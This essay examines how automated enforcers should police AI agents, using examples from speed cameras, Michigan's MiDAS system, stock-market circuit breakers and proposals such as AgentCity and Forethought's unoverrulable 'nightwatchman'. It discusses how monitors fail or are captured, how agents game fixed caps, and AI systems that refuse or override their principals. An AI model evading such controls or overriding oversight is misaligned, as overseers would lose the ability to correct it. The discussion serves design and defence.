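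Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes strict laws with limited enforcement as "optimal hypocrisy", in which activists get the rule they wanted and most people carry on as before. His example is a motorway in Maryland with a limit of 55 miles an hour, where a driver who kept to the limit would risk being hit from behind. A machine that enforced the limit exactly would apply a stricter law than the one drivers are used to. In Michigan, the agency's consultants wanted to reverse a culture of leniency, in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. The error rate that followed suggests that their hesitation had been a safeguard.

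Leniency can also be unfair, since officials may not extend it to everyone. *Study: Chicago Speed Cameras More Equitable Than Police* (Ionescu, 2024) reports an analysis that found the city's cameras issued tickets at rates closer to the community's racial makeup than police officers did. This is a good reason to automate detection, but it does not show that the threshold or the fine is right.

In *AI and Microdirectives*, published on Schneier on Security, Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier describe where exact enforcement might lead. A microdirective is an instruction that tells one person how to comply with the law in one situation, such as how fast to drive on this road this morning. Penney and Schneier see an existing example in the vast numbers of automated copyright notices that tell recipients to take something down or prove that it is lawful. They fear that machines could produce so many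 microdirectives, by such complicated reasoning, that nobody could understand the law well enough to challenge it. Defendants already struggle to examine the software in breathalysers. Penney's research has found that personal legal threats make people less willing to speak or act freely. Penney and Schneier would restrict automatic enforcement to areas such as routine administration, where it is less likely to have this effect.

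Much of this does not apply when the target is software. An agent has no free speech to lose, and its developer can give it the exact rule and test the agent before anyone relies on it. The furniture maker loses little if software strictly enforces the £2,000 limit on invoices, because it chose that limit knowing that software would enforce it.

The problem of counting offences does carry over. Suppose a platform deletes any agent after three violations, and the purchasing agent makes an improper payment every 40 seconds. If each payment counts separately, the agent would be deleted 80 seconds after the first one. If the platform counts the whole run as one violation, the agent would get only a warning. Any system of escalating penalties needs a rule for counting violations, and a minimum time between penalties would limit the harm if that rule is badly written.

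The objection about freedom applies again when someone uses an agent to publish comments, look up medical information or complain to a landlord, because an enforcer that blocks the agent restricts its user. Users may also avoid lawful requests that come close to breaking a rule, for fear of losing an agent they depend on. The case for leniency is much stronger for an agent that speaks on somebody's behalf than for one that sorts photographs, where it is weak.

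### Control of the enforcer

Whoever controls an enforcer that can stop any agent on a platform has power over every business that relies on those agents. The controller could be the owner, a dishonest employee or an intruder. Turchin lists private use of a government's AI among the dangers of his own proposal for AI police.

Changing a single setting in an automated enforcement system can affect people across a city. ProPublica reports that Chicago last expanded its speed-camera programme mainly by lowering the speed at which drivers get a ticket, not by adding cameras. That was an official decision that the public could see and dispute, but an intruder who gained access to a large enforcer's settings could make a similar change secretly.

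The owner's interests can also differ from those of honest targets. *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* summarises a complaint which alleges that the Michigan agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. An agency that collects the penalties has little financial reason to look for false findings, although the fund's growth does not prove that anyone wanted them.

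Caps limit the damage an intruder can do by taking over the enforcer. If the enforcer can only pause a few agents for an hour, the intruder can disrupt a morning's work but can't destroy the company, as they could by deleting all of its agents. This protection fails if the intruder can also change the caps, so the people and software that run the enforcer should not be able to change them.

An enforcer that is an AI system may go wrong even if nobody has broken into it. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents misused reports in settings they had never seen in training. An enforcer built on the same model could have the same flaw, and it would have far more power than a marketing agent. It might also share its targets' blind spots, as Ghanem warned. A cap is useful because it works even if nobody has discovered the flaw, provided that simple, separate software applies the cap.

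### What a capped enforcer gives up

Rule-breaking agents would not limit their own actions to match a cap on the enforcer. An enforcer limited to pausing 50 agents an hour would have needed about 14 hours to stop the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face, and the agents it had not yet paused could have continued in the meantime.

Weak enforcement can also be expensive, as Michigan later found. An audit reported by Bridge Michigan found that the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. The agency paid out roughly $39.9 billion between March 2020 and June 2022. According to WXYZ, the state's auditors found that this included billions in fraudulent overpayments, while the agency had identified only about $342,000 in overpayments caused by intentional false claims. These figures are not evidence that caps cause fraud, because the pandemic brought an exceptional number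 of claims and the agency removed controls rather than capping them. Still, an assessment of caps has to count undetected fraud as well as wrongful accusations.

Some caps help attackers much more than others. A limit on how many agents the enforcer may pause helps a large group of attackers, but a ban on deleting agents hardly does, since pausing attackers is enough to stop them. The hardest case is a sudden surge of flags, which could mean either a mass attack or a faulty detector. Either way, a cap on numbers keeps the enforcer from pausing more agents until a person has looked. That is right if the detector is faulty, but may be disastrous if the attack is real. A company that expects attacks by large groups should set the number high and rely more on limits on the severity and duration of the enforcer's measures.

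Targets can also plan around a fixed cap. Suppose a fraudster's agent makes $6,000 an hour and the enforcer can pause it for only ten minutes in each hour. The fraudster loses $1,000 an hour and may regard that as a cost of doing business. Keeping the cap secret would make planning harder, but honest owners wouldn't know what might happen to their agents either. Penney and Schneier's worry about law that nobody can read would then apply.

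Random enforcement is another way to be less predictable. Hot Air's *Why robocops need to be less efficient than human cops* considers software that tickets only one speeding driver in four, then asks what officials would tell the family of someone killed by a driver the software had let go. Officials would struggle to give a good answer. A better way to deter the fraudster is to rely on people, since the cap applies only to the software. They can follow a ten-minute pause with a ban, and if the fraudster knows that they will, risking the pause is no longer worthwhile. An organisation can publish its rules and maximum penalties while keeping the details of its detection methods private.

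### An enforcer nobody can overrule

The replies so far depend on people having time to step in after the automatic stage. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, makes the case for an enforcer in a future where they would not have that time. People and machines have settled other stars and galaxies, and news of a crime might take millions of years to reach anyone who could punish it. Some crimes would also leave nobody alive to punish them. Forethought's most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything in a region growing at the speed of light. Forethought is also concerned about suffering on an astronomical scale and a wasteful race to seize resources.

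Even a tiny risk at each settlement makes such a disaster nearly certain if there are enough settlements. If each of ten billion settlements had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be more than 99.99%. Forethought therefore proposes that every departing spacecraft carry a "nightwatchman", an AI far more capable than people. It would keep overwhelming power over the settlement it helped to found, and no one living there could overrule it. It would prevent a short list of prohibited acts and stop any new spacecraft from leaving without a nightwatchman of its own.

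Turchin reaches a similar conclusion from a much nearer danger, a self-improving superintelligence, which he assumes nobody can make safe. No existing authority can watch every laboratory and individual who might build one, so he thinks only a system of worldwide control could prevent it. On this view, an enforcer with a strong rival is too weak to keep anyone safe. He expects two superpowers balancing each other to work much less well than worldwide control, because each would be tempted to rush towards superintelligence to get ahead of the other.

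If a single violation could wipe out humanity, review and compensation afterward would be worthless, and a cap that sometimes lets a violation through would defeat the purpose of having an enforcer. Supporters of caps have to answer this argument directly, not just cite MiDAS.

However, Forethought does limit which rules the nightwatchman may enforce, though not how much force it may use. The nightwatchman would let settlers govern themselves in everything outside its list of rules, accept changes to the list from legitimate authorities, and perhaps switch itself off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. It would still have great power over daily life, since it might have to monitor every large industrial site to make sure nobody was building anything forbidden.

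Forethought acknowledges that its plan could lock in a bad set of rules. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while rogue settlers could get around one that is too narrow or alter one that is too easy to change. Identical nightwatchmen would also share any fault. Using different designs would help, but it would also make it more likely that at least one is defective.

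Suppose that each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and that there are 100 settlements. With one shared design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman fails and a 99% chance that none does. With 100 different designs, the chance that all of them fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. A company that uses several kinds of monitoring software can survive the failure of one, so variety is safer for it. If one failure could destroy everything, the shared design is safer because it makes any failure less likely. The case for a uniform, unchallengeable enforcer therefore depends on threats that could destroy everything after a single failure, which few enforcers of AI systems will ever face.

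The need for a local enforcer with unchallengeable power also depends on distance. On Earth, an order to stop an agent can cross the world in a fraction of a second, and a temporary hold gives people time to decide what to do next. But a hold after the first violation would come too late to prevent immediate, irreversible harms, such as the release of a dangerous design. To prevent that violation, an all-powerful enforcer would have to watch everyone who might commit it. Restricting what the AI system can do in the first place requires much less power over other people.

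Turchin's route would also give a government a strong reason to act before it had tested the system or agreed on its rules with anyone else. He expects the technological lead that would make worldwide control possible to be temporary, perhaps lasting no more than a year, and he says a smaller lead would make the takeover riskier and possibly more violent.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. It expects AI systems with mathematically provable limits to make such guarantees possible eventually, but says that nobody can achieve perfect reliability today. In Michigan, even a few if-then rules were wrong for 22 months. Forethought also says that we should not currently trust any government with this power.

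## Setting the limits on an automated enforcer

Few enforcers need as much power as a nightwatchman. The designer of an ordinary enforcer must set six limits, and the table shows how they might look at the hypothetical company that runs a million agent sessions a day.

| Limit | Failure it guards against | Possible setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems it may touch | A mistake spreads to systems that other people rely on | The company's own agents, except those that run payroll |
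| Which actions it may take | A false flag causes permanent damage | Warn, redirect, rate-limit or pause |
| How many actions an hour | One faulty rule stops everything | 100 pauses, then rate limits only |
| How long an action lasts without a person | A temporary hold turns into a punishment | Four hours |
| What evidence it must record | Nobody can check or reverse the decision | The rule, the measurement that broke it, the action and the time |
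| A ban on widening its own powers | All the other limits disappear | It cannot change its settings, issue credentials or copy itself |

The first limit should be a list of systems the enforcer may touch, because a list of forbidden systems would omit any system the company installs later. The list should exclude the logs and the tools that reviewers use to lift a pause, or a faulty enforcer could lock out the people who would correct it. Withholding the login to a system is also safer than telling an AI model to leave that system alone. The decision rule determines which actions the enforcer may take, since it gives software the actions that do little harm when they are wrong.

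The hourly limit needs some arithmetic. This company's detector raises about 46 flags an hour, so a limit of 100 pauses makes no difference on an ordinary day. If a bad update made every session look suspicious, an unlimited enforcer would pause about 41,700 sessions an hour at $50 each, or roughly $2.1 million. With the limit, the company loses $5,000 an hour. A designer can work backward from the loss the company could bear:

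hourly limit = largest acceptable loss / (cost of a mistaken action × hours until a person looks).

If the company can bear a loss of $10,000 and someone always checks within two hours, the limit is 100 pauses an hour. But an enforcer with that limit would need seven hours to pause 700 attackers, so the setting in the table lets it keep applying rate limits after the hundredth pause. Rate limits also do some harm to honest owners, so the enforcer should page a person at the hundredth pause.

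The enforcer should record each action before taking it. If it pauses an agent and then crashes before writing the record, the agent's owner has no explanation for the pause. But if the enforcer could never act without a record, an attacker would be able to disable it by disabling its log, so it needs a second place to write.

The ban on widening powers has to cover copies, since an enforcer could otherwise start a second version of itself with a fresh allowance of 100 pauses. Software outside all the copies should count the pauses. The ban should also cover credentials, because the agents in the July break-in created administrator accounts, and an enforcer that can issue logins could do the same. In an emergency, two people might grant the enforcer more power for a few hours, but that power should then expire automatically.

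### Five seconds in May 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have more experience than anyone else with automatic enforcement that has narrow powers. Their most famous success came during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when one firm's automated program was selling E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to joint findings by two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program sold about 35,000 of a planned 75,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45 p.m. The contracts sold were worth $1.9 billion. Investors who were reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

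At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

The pause only stopped the exchange from completing orders, and traders could still enter, change or cancel them, according to IFM (2011). It was meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. The software did not have to work out who had caused the fall, and it did not stop the program that was selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program continued until 2:51, by which time prices were rising.

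A five-second trading pause can end a price collapse because it gives other people time to decide to buy. The same pause would only delay an agent that is deleting a library's photographs, because nobody would use the time to intervene. Designers of enforcers for agents can still copy the pause's narrow scope and, as with the pause, require no finding of guilt.

One success is also limited evidence, since prices might have steadied without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising both regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. The committee did not call for an overhaul.

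The pause also covered only futures. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* treats the trouble in individual stocks as a separate liquidity crisis, meaning a shortage of people willing to trade. The overall fall was too small to trigger the existing market-wide circuit breakers.

The SEC closed this gap in June 2010 by approving a five-minute pause for any large company's stock that moved sharply within five minutes. It extended the rule to nearly all listed stocks a year later. But completed trades triggered the pause, so a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a stock, as the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down". Exchanges now refuse trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes, which blocks a mistaken order before it can cause a pause.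 They pause trading for five minutes only if the price does not return to the band within 15 seconds.

The market-wide rules also have steps. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day.

### More than a thousand halts in one day

The most severe test of the new rules came on 24 August 2015. The most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen more than 5% before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Exchanges then halted trading 1,278 times, more than 40 times the average of about 29 pauses a day that the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) cites for an ordinary 78-day period.

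InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts hit 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks, for an average of more than three halts each. Four in five exchange-traded products had none. Other safeguards had kept nearly half of the stocks that the funds held from trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the open. Without those stocks trading, fund prices fell rapidly, which helped to trigger the halts.

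Markets Media notes that trading halts also occasionally make prices harder to see and keep a stock from recovering after a sharp drop.

The ICI, a trade body for investment funds, argued that the halts had worked but that exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening. One exchange held an auction and restricted the price at which a fund could reopen, while others used different methods. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports an SEC study's finding that opening procedures and trading regulations had made the volatility worse.

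The halts also had common causes. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, link them to a surge in trading and a shortage of people willing to take the other side. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. A designer who had estimated the number of halts from ordinary days, assuming each happened independently, would have been badly wrong. The designer of an enforcer could make the same mistake when many agents depend on one model or data source.

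Regulators and exchanges made two main changes. From July 2016, if a stock had no opening trade, exchanges based its first price band on the previous day's closing price instead of the midpoint between the opening offers to buy and sell, which was often misleading. This made pauses, which briefly stop all trading in a stock, less likely in these stocks, but the SEC's contractor found that long "straddle states", which stop only some trading, became more likely. In a straddle state, the best available price on one side of the market lies outside the band, so nobody can trade at it.

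In January 2017 the SEC approved the other change, which requires a pause to last until the stock's main exchange has reopened trading, even if that takes more than ten minutes (Federal Register, 2017). No other exchange may reopen trading in the stock first, according to Markets Media.

These repairs depended on good records. The contractor could examine 6.2 million straddle states over 609 trading days because exchanges had logged them. A company that recorded only the total number of pauses would not know which rule to fix.

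### Circuit breakers for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes similar circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents hire and pay one another. The researchers worry that a group of agents could together become far more capable than any of its members. Software would therefore monitor the whole market for sudden increases in transactions between agents, for one group taking an unusual share of the resources, and for agents inventing new tools unusually fast.

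Crossing a threshold would first trigger local measures, such as higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents. In the worst case, the software would pause all non-essential activity. Every halt would lead to further analysis, and full activity would resume only after the problem had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

That condition is safer than a five-minute timer if an attack is under way, but the proposal sets no deadline for the classification. Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and stopping a market for that long might do more damage than the anomaly. The proposal also gives no numerical thresholds. Some would be secret, because the proposal assumes that agents will learn to stay just below any trigger they know about.

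The proposal goes beyond containment in one respect. Agents would deposit money before taking on risky tasks and automatically lose it if an independent AI overseer found they had been malicious or negligent. Negligence is a difficult legal judgement, so it would be better for software to freeze the deposit and a person to decide whether the owner loses it.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a more detailed system for agents with different owners. People set the thresholds for freezing an agent, the minimum deposits and how fast reputations change. The agents vote on budgets, deadlines and quality standards for their work but cannot change the limits on themselves. Software uses two scoring models from different suppliers to compare each agent's behaviour with its own past behaviour, and freezes work that looks too unusual. A panel of at least five people, preferably seven, can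 then lift the freeze or order a sanction.

Other limits apply to the system's ordinary operation. A failed task can go back for revision up to three times. An agent's reputation can raise or lower its pay by at most 25%. In a market of 15 or more agents, no single agent may take more than about 63% of the work.

| | US stock markets | *Distributional AGI Safety* | *AgentCity* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
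| Trigger | Price movements | Unusual activity across a market of agents | An agent's departure from its past behaviour |
| Thresholds | Public percentages | No figures, and some would be secret | People set them |
| Strongest automatic stop | Closing the market for the day | Pausing all non-essential activity | Freezing an agent's work |
| What ends a stop | A timer or a reopening procedure | Classification of the problem | A panel's decision |
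| Evidence | Years of use | None yet from practice | A planned simulation |

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed. Ruan and Zhang designed an experiment in which 200 agents work for 200 rounds under four versions of the rules, ranging from no rules to the complete system, with ten runs of each version. Halfway through, they remove 20 of the most reputable agents and add 15 hostile ones, five of which vote as a bloc. They predict that the panel will respond within two rounds of an alert about the bloc.

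The experiment will not show how quickly people would lift a mistaken freeze, because a program with fixed rules stands in for the panel. The design also leaves the choice of the main AI model open and defers a full test against attackers to another paper. For now, the only evidence here of how such limits work in real use comes from the stock markets, where the software only had to compare prices.

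### When a hold runs out

Suppose the enforcer pauses an agent at 2 a.m., the pause has a four-hour limit, and nobody has reviewed it by 6 a.m. The software then has to either let the agent resume or keep it stopped.

The agent's owner has a good argument for letting it resume when a pause reaches its time limit, since the owner cannot make a reviewer turn up. At the invented company, more than nine in ten paused sessions involve no rule violation. If a pause continues past its limit, the owner suffers a penalty that no person has approved. A timer that releases the agent also gives the enforcer's operator a reason to hire enough reviewers.

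If a pause expires after four hours without a review, the agent can resume even though nobody has checked that it is safe. An attacker would only have to wait, and could trigger hundreds of false alarms elsewhere to keep reviewers busy until its own pause ran out.

US exchanges have used both approaches. The five-second futures pause in 2010 ended on a timer, while a stock pause since 2017 continues until the main exchange has reopened trading. As a compromise, if a pause begins in the last ten minutes of the day, the stock goes straight to the exchange's closing procedure, according to the Federal Register (2013). Staying stopped is less of a burden here than for a paused agent, because exchanges run reopening procedures routinely, while the agent may be waiting for someone who is asleep.

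Straddle states show what can happen when a restriction has no time limit and a person must choose to end it. A stock's main exchange could end one by declaring a pause, but by late 2016 no exchange had done so. On an average day, 66 straddle states lasted half an hour or more. The harm was probably small because most straddle states involved thinly traded stocks, but designers can't assume that people will use a power they are given.

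The choice can follow the same logic as the original decision to pause, with hourly figures. Let p be the chance that the target broke a rule, h the harm it would do in an hour if it did, and c the hourly cost of stopping a target that broke none. The agent should stay stopped if

p × h > (1 − p) × c.

A designer can often do better by letting the agent resume with restrictions. For example, a purchasing agent might be allowed to prepare invoices but not pay them. Suppose 8.7% of flags are right, a rule-breaking agent does $10,000 of harm an hour, and a mistaken pause costs $50 an hour. Restrictions reduce the harm to $100 an hour and cost an honest owner $10 an hour.

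| When the hold runs out | Average cost per agent per hour |
| --- | --- |
| The agent resumes fully | $870 |
| The agent stays stopped | $46 |
| The agent resumes with restrictions | $18 |

The restrictions are the best choice here as long as they keep a rule-breaking agent's harm below about $420 an hour. If the restrictions might fail, or if a single action could do irreversible harm, the agent should stay stopped. If the possible harm is smaller than the value of the lost work, the agent should resume full operation.

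Whichever default applies, an expired hold should page someone more senior. The enforcer also shouldn't be able to renew a hold on the same evidence, since it could then keep an agent stopped indefinitely by renewing every four hours. If the agent stays stopped by default, the operator needs another reason to act quickly, such as having to compensate owners for time beyond the limit.

### Dividing the enforcer's work

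Limits on the software do not restrain the people who set those limits. One remedy is to have different parties write the rules, detect violations, act on them and judge them, so that nobody can invent an offence, find someone guilty of it and collect the fine. Even Ye and Steinhardt's reliability score partly separates these roles, because an agent that reports a competitor does not decide whether the report is true.

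Stock markets also divide the work. Exchanges propose rules and the SEC approves them. Exchange software applies the price bands, and a stock's main exchange controls its reopening. MIAX (2026), a filing by a US exchange, explains that during a regulatory halt, other exchanges must also stop trading the stock until its main exchange allows trading to resume.

The furniture maker could set up a simple version. Its finance director would write the payment rules, a security company would watch for violations, the bank would freeze the account, and an outside accountant would review the freeze.

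Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues for separating planning, execution and evaluation within AI systems, because an agent that does all three has no check on it. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and it promotes a system built around a digital token from Ruan's own organisation. The argument doesn't depend on the token, though, and a company could apply it with ordinary software and contracts.

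*AgentCity* puts this into practice by having agents write the rules for their tasks, software apply them and people judge disputes. The separation is incomplete because the panel that reviews freezes can also amend the system's constitution, so it could change the rule to match a wrong decision.

Panel members also put up deposits. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of the project's value, which they say makes bribery irrational. But someone who could capture the project's whole value would still keep between a fifth and a third of it after paying the bribes. To deter that person, the deposits would have to exceed what a briber could gain.

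Separate parties can still fail together if they all rely on the same compromised AI model, so *AgentCity* calls for models from several suppliers. It acknowledges that no defence remains if the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

Enforcement can be divided among several parties without much delay, because only detection and action have to happen quickly. The rules exist before the incident, judgement can wait until afterward, and the security company's software can send the bank an order in seconds. The usual objection, that more parties mean more delay, would apply if the handovers were slow. If four parties each took three minutes to hand the purchasing case to the next, the furniture maker would lose £34,200. The trouble in August 2015 came from several exchanges sharing the job of reopening trading, and the repair gave one of them the final say. A designer should therefore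 separate different jobs but make one party responsible for each.

### Enforcers that refuse illegal orders

An order can respect every limit in the table at the start of this section and still be illegal. Suppose a minister tells a government's enforcement software to pause the AI agents that an opposition newspaper uses to prepare its website. The pause is reversible, affects only a few agents and lasts four hours. If the newspaper's agents are on the permitted list, none of the limits would prevent it.

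As a further safeguard, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. An official who wants to abuse power has usually needed other people's help, and some of those people refuse, resign or tell a journalist. AI agents that obey every order would remove this check. The proposal would place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and focus on laws such as core constitutional protections and criminal law.

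Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think that is no longer necessary, because current AI models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. That makes the idea more practical but doesn't make the models' answers reliable. Programmers disagreed about how many tickets a speeding driver should get, even though a speed limit is a number. An enforcer would have to answer less precise questions, such as whether a search was reasonable or an emergency was real, and sometimes only the person giving the order would know the relevant facts. It might act illegally on a forged warrant, or refuse an unusual but lawful order during an attack.

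The developer would also gain influence, because training would affect how the software interpreted disputed laws. A government might reasonably object to a private company settling such questions, and citizens might object if the government trained the software itself.

These problems are smaller if the software refuses only clearly illegal orders and sends doubtful ones to a lawyer or a court. It could still briefly hold a doubtful order if waiting for their decision would be dangerous and it had the legal authority. When the software refuses an order, it should only decline to act. If it could also lock the minister's account or pause other government systems to block the order, a mistaken reading of the law would give it powers nobody had granted.

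## Where to place human decisions, and how to keep them real

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if that person can judge it and has the power to act on that judgment. Both depend partly on when the person is brought in. Someone who reviews pauses the next morning has more time to ask questions than someone who has to approve every pause, even at 2 a.m.

### Five positions compared

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "human in the loop" can describe someone who approves a plan, confirms one transaction or investigates an incident, and that the person has different information in each position. Five positions matter most in enforcement.

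| Position | Delay before the enforcer acts | Errors the person can catch | How it decays into a formality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | As long as the person takes to answer | A wrong target or too harsh a response, before it does harm | People approve out of habit |
| Vetoing within a window | The length of the window | Mistakes obvious enough to spot in that time | Nobody is watching, and silence counts as consent |
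| Reviewing afterwards | None | Mistakes that someone can still reverse | Cases pile up, and reviewers confirm what has already happened |
| Sampling cases | None | Faults that affect many cases | The sample shrinks, or nobody acts on the findings |
| Setting rules in advance | None, unless a rule says to ask | Problems the rule-writers foresaw | Rules go out of date, or send every case back to a person |

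If the duty manager takes twenty minutes to approve a freeze, the furniture maker loses thirty payments. In return, the manager can catch a mistaken freeze before it does any harm. How well this protection works depends on what the manager sees. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

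*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent acted without a prompt, often because users preferred that to answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Those users were approving an agent's ordinary work, but a manager who receives the message "Suspend session 48213?" is no better informed, because it doesn't show what the suspension would affect.

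A person who approves a whole plan gets fewer prompts but can't catch errors in the details. A manager might agree to "pause every agent that received this morning's update" without realising that one of them runs the payroll.

A two-minute veto window would cost the furniture maker three payments, worth £5,700. It works well if someone is at a screen. If nobody is, the record looks the same as if the manager had thought about the freeze and agreed. The software should at least log whether anyone opened the alert.

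A person who reviews the enforcer's action afterwards has better evidence, because by morning they can phone the finance director and ask about the supplier. But the review cannot help if that action was irreversible.

Sampling finds common faults but often misses rare ones. A random sample of 50 cases will almost certainly include a fault that affects 10% of cases, but has about a 60% chance of missing one that affects 1%. Sampling also doesn't help the owner of a wrongly paused agent if nobody picks that case for review.

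Setting rules in advance looks like the best compromise, since people can think before an incident happens. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

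The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those who were asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the AI reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, they approved 133 themselves.

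Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't explain why people approved more under their own rules. Even people who were asked to approve every action let through roughly 40% of what they should have stopped. The finding about "ask" is the most useful one for someone designing an enforcer. If a company's rules refer every kind of violation to a person, the company has only postponed its decisions and will need staff to make them.

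### The three tiers of *Virtual Agent Economies*

Some designs combine these positions by letting software handle routine cases and pass the rest to people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose one for markets in which AI agents trade with each other:

1. Automatic overseers watch the market in real time. They enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or danger to the whole market.
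2. Automated adjudicators take up flagged cases. They can place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while they gather the relevant data.
3. Human experts judge only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

The design also needs a tamper-proof record of what every agent did, so that an investigator can trace the cause of a problem. In the purchasing case, an overseer would flag the third payment. An adjudicator would freeze further payments to that supplier and collect the approved list and any recent contracts. An accountant would see the case only if the adjudicator passed it on.

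This goes further than holding an agent until a person decides, because software would apparently settle most cases on its own. The paper's recommendations describe a simpler version, in which automatic protocols contain the harm and people review the difficult cases, with no separate adjudicator in between. Neither version has been tested. Tomašev and colleagues write that theory alone isn't enough and call for supervised pilots on limited problems, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

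The description of the tiers doesn't specify who decides which cases are high-stakes. If the adjudicator decides, a case it wrongly treats as routine never reaches the person who might notice the mistake. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses reversibility and likely damage to decide which cases pass a similar gate, but somebody still has to set the thresholds, and the damage depends on who is affected, since a freelancer might lose their only client over a pause that costs a large firm $50.

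Novelty is even harder to define. Software can recognise an unfamiliar case only by comparing it with familiar ones, and a competent fraudster will try to look familiar.

The people accountable for the harm should therefore write the definition of "high-stakes", and owners of paused agents should be able to ask for a person to review the pause. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases the software settled on its own. Suppose the software at the invented company with a million agent sessions a day refers only 5% of the 1,095 daily flags to people, who spend ten minutes on each. Two reviewers could handle those 55 cases. Checking 50 of the other 1,040 would require only one more reviewer and would help the company find out whether the software refers the right cases.

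### A staffing example

If people at the invented company spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take about 183 hours a day. The earlier estimate of 23 reviewers assumed that each person judged cases for eight hours a day without a break. With six productive hours each, the company would need 31 reviewers.

If it hires ten reviewers, they can review 360 cases a day, which leaves 735 unreviewed. If they pick cases at random, the unreviewed cases include about 64 of the 95 real violations. After five days the backlog is 3,675 cases.

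Ten reviewers could also clear the whole queue by spending three minutes and 17 seconds on each case. The backlog would disappear from the manager's weekly report, and the report would not show that the reviews had become worse.

The company has better ways to reduce the work. It could improve the detector to raise half as many false flags. It could also group flags that share a cause. If 600 of the flags come from 20 causes, such as a software update that makes many agents look suspicious, a reviewer might spend twenty minutes on each group and judge the other 495 flags individually. If 250 of those 495 involve agents that can do little harm, reviewers could check one in five of those 250.

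| Arrangement | Hours of review a day | Reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every flag separately | 183 | 31 |
| Half as many false flags | 99 | 17 |
| Original flags, with 600 of them in 20 groups | 89 | 15 |
| The same groups, with sampling of low-risk flags | 56 | 10 |

Grouping cases can hide a real violation among 30 false alarms, so reviewers should open a few cases from every group. Sampling leaves 200 low-risk cases a day unreviewed, and the company has to decide in advance what happens when the holds on those cases expire.

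Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of people who work in security operations centres experience burnout, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. They recommend matching the amount of monitoring to each agent's risk. They also describe how Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of one safeguard from 23% to about 1% by running a check that uses little computation on everything, and a more intensive one only on what the first check flagged.

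The invented company could do something similar by having a slower, more thorough program check each flag before a person does. If that program removed half of the false flags but also one in ten of the true ones, nine or ten real violations a day would never reach a reviewer. Some of the sampled cases should therefore come from the flags the program removed.

### Evidence on automation bias

Even a fully staffed review can fail. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less its operators practice the work they must take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* builds on this idea and argues that overseeing agents has the same effect. It cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if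 it passed its tests.

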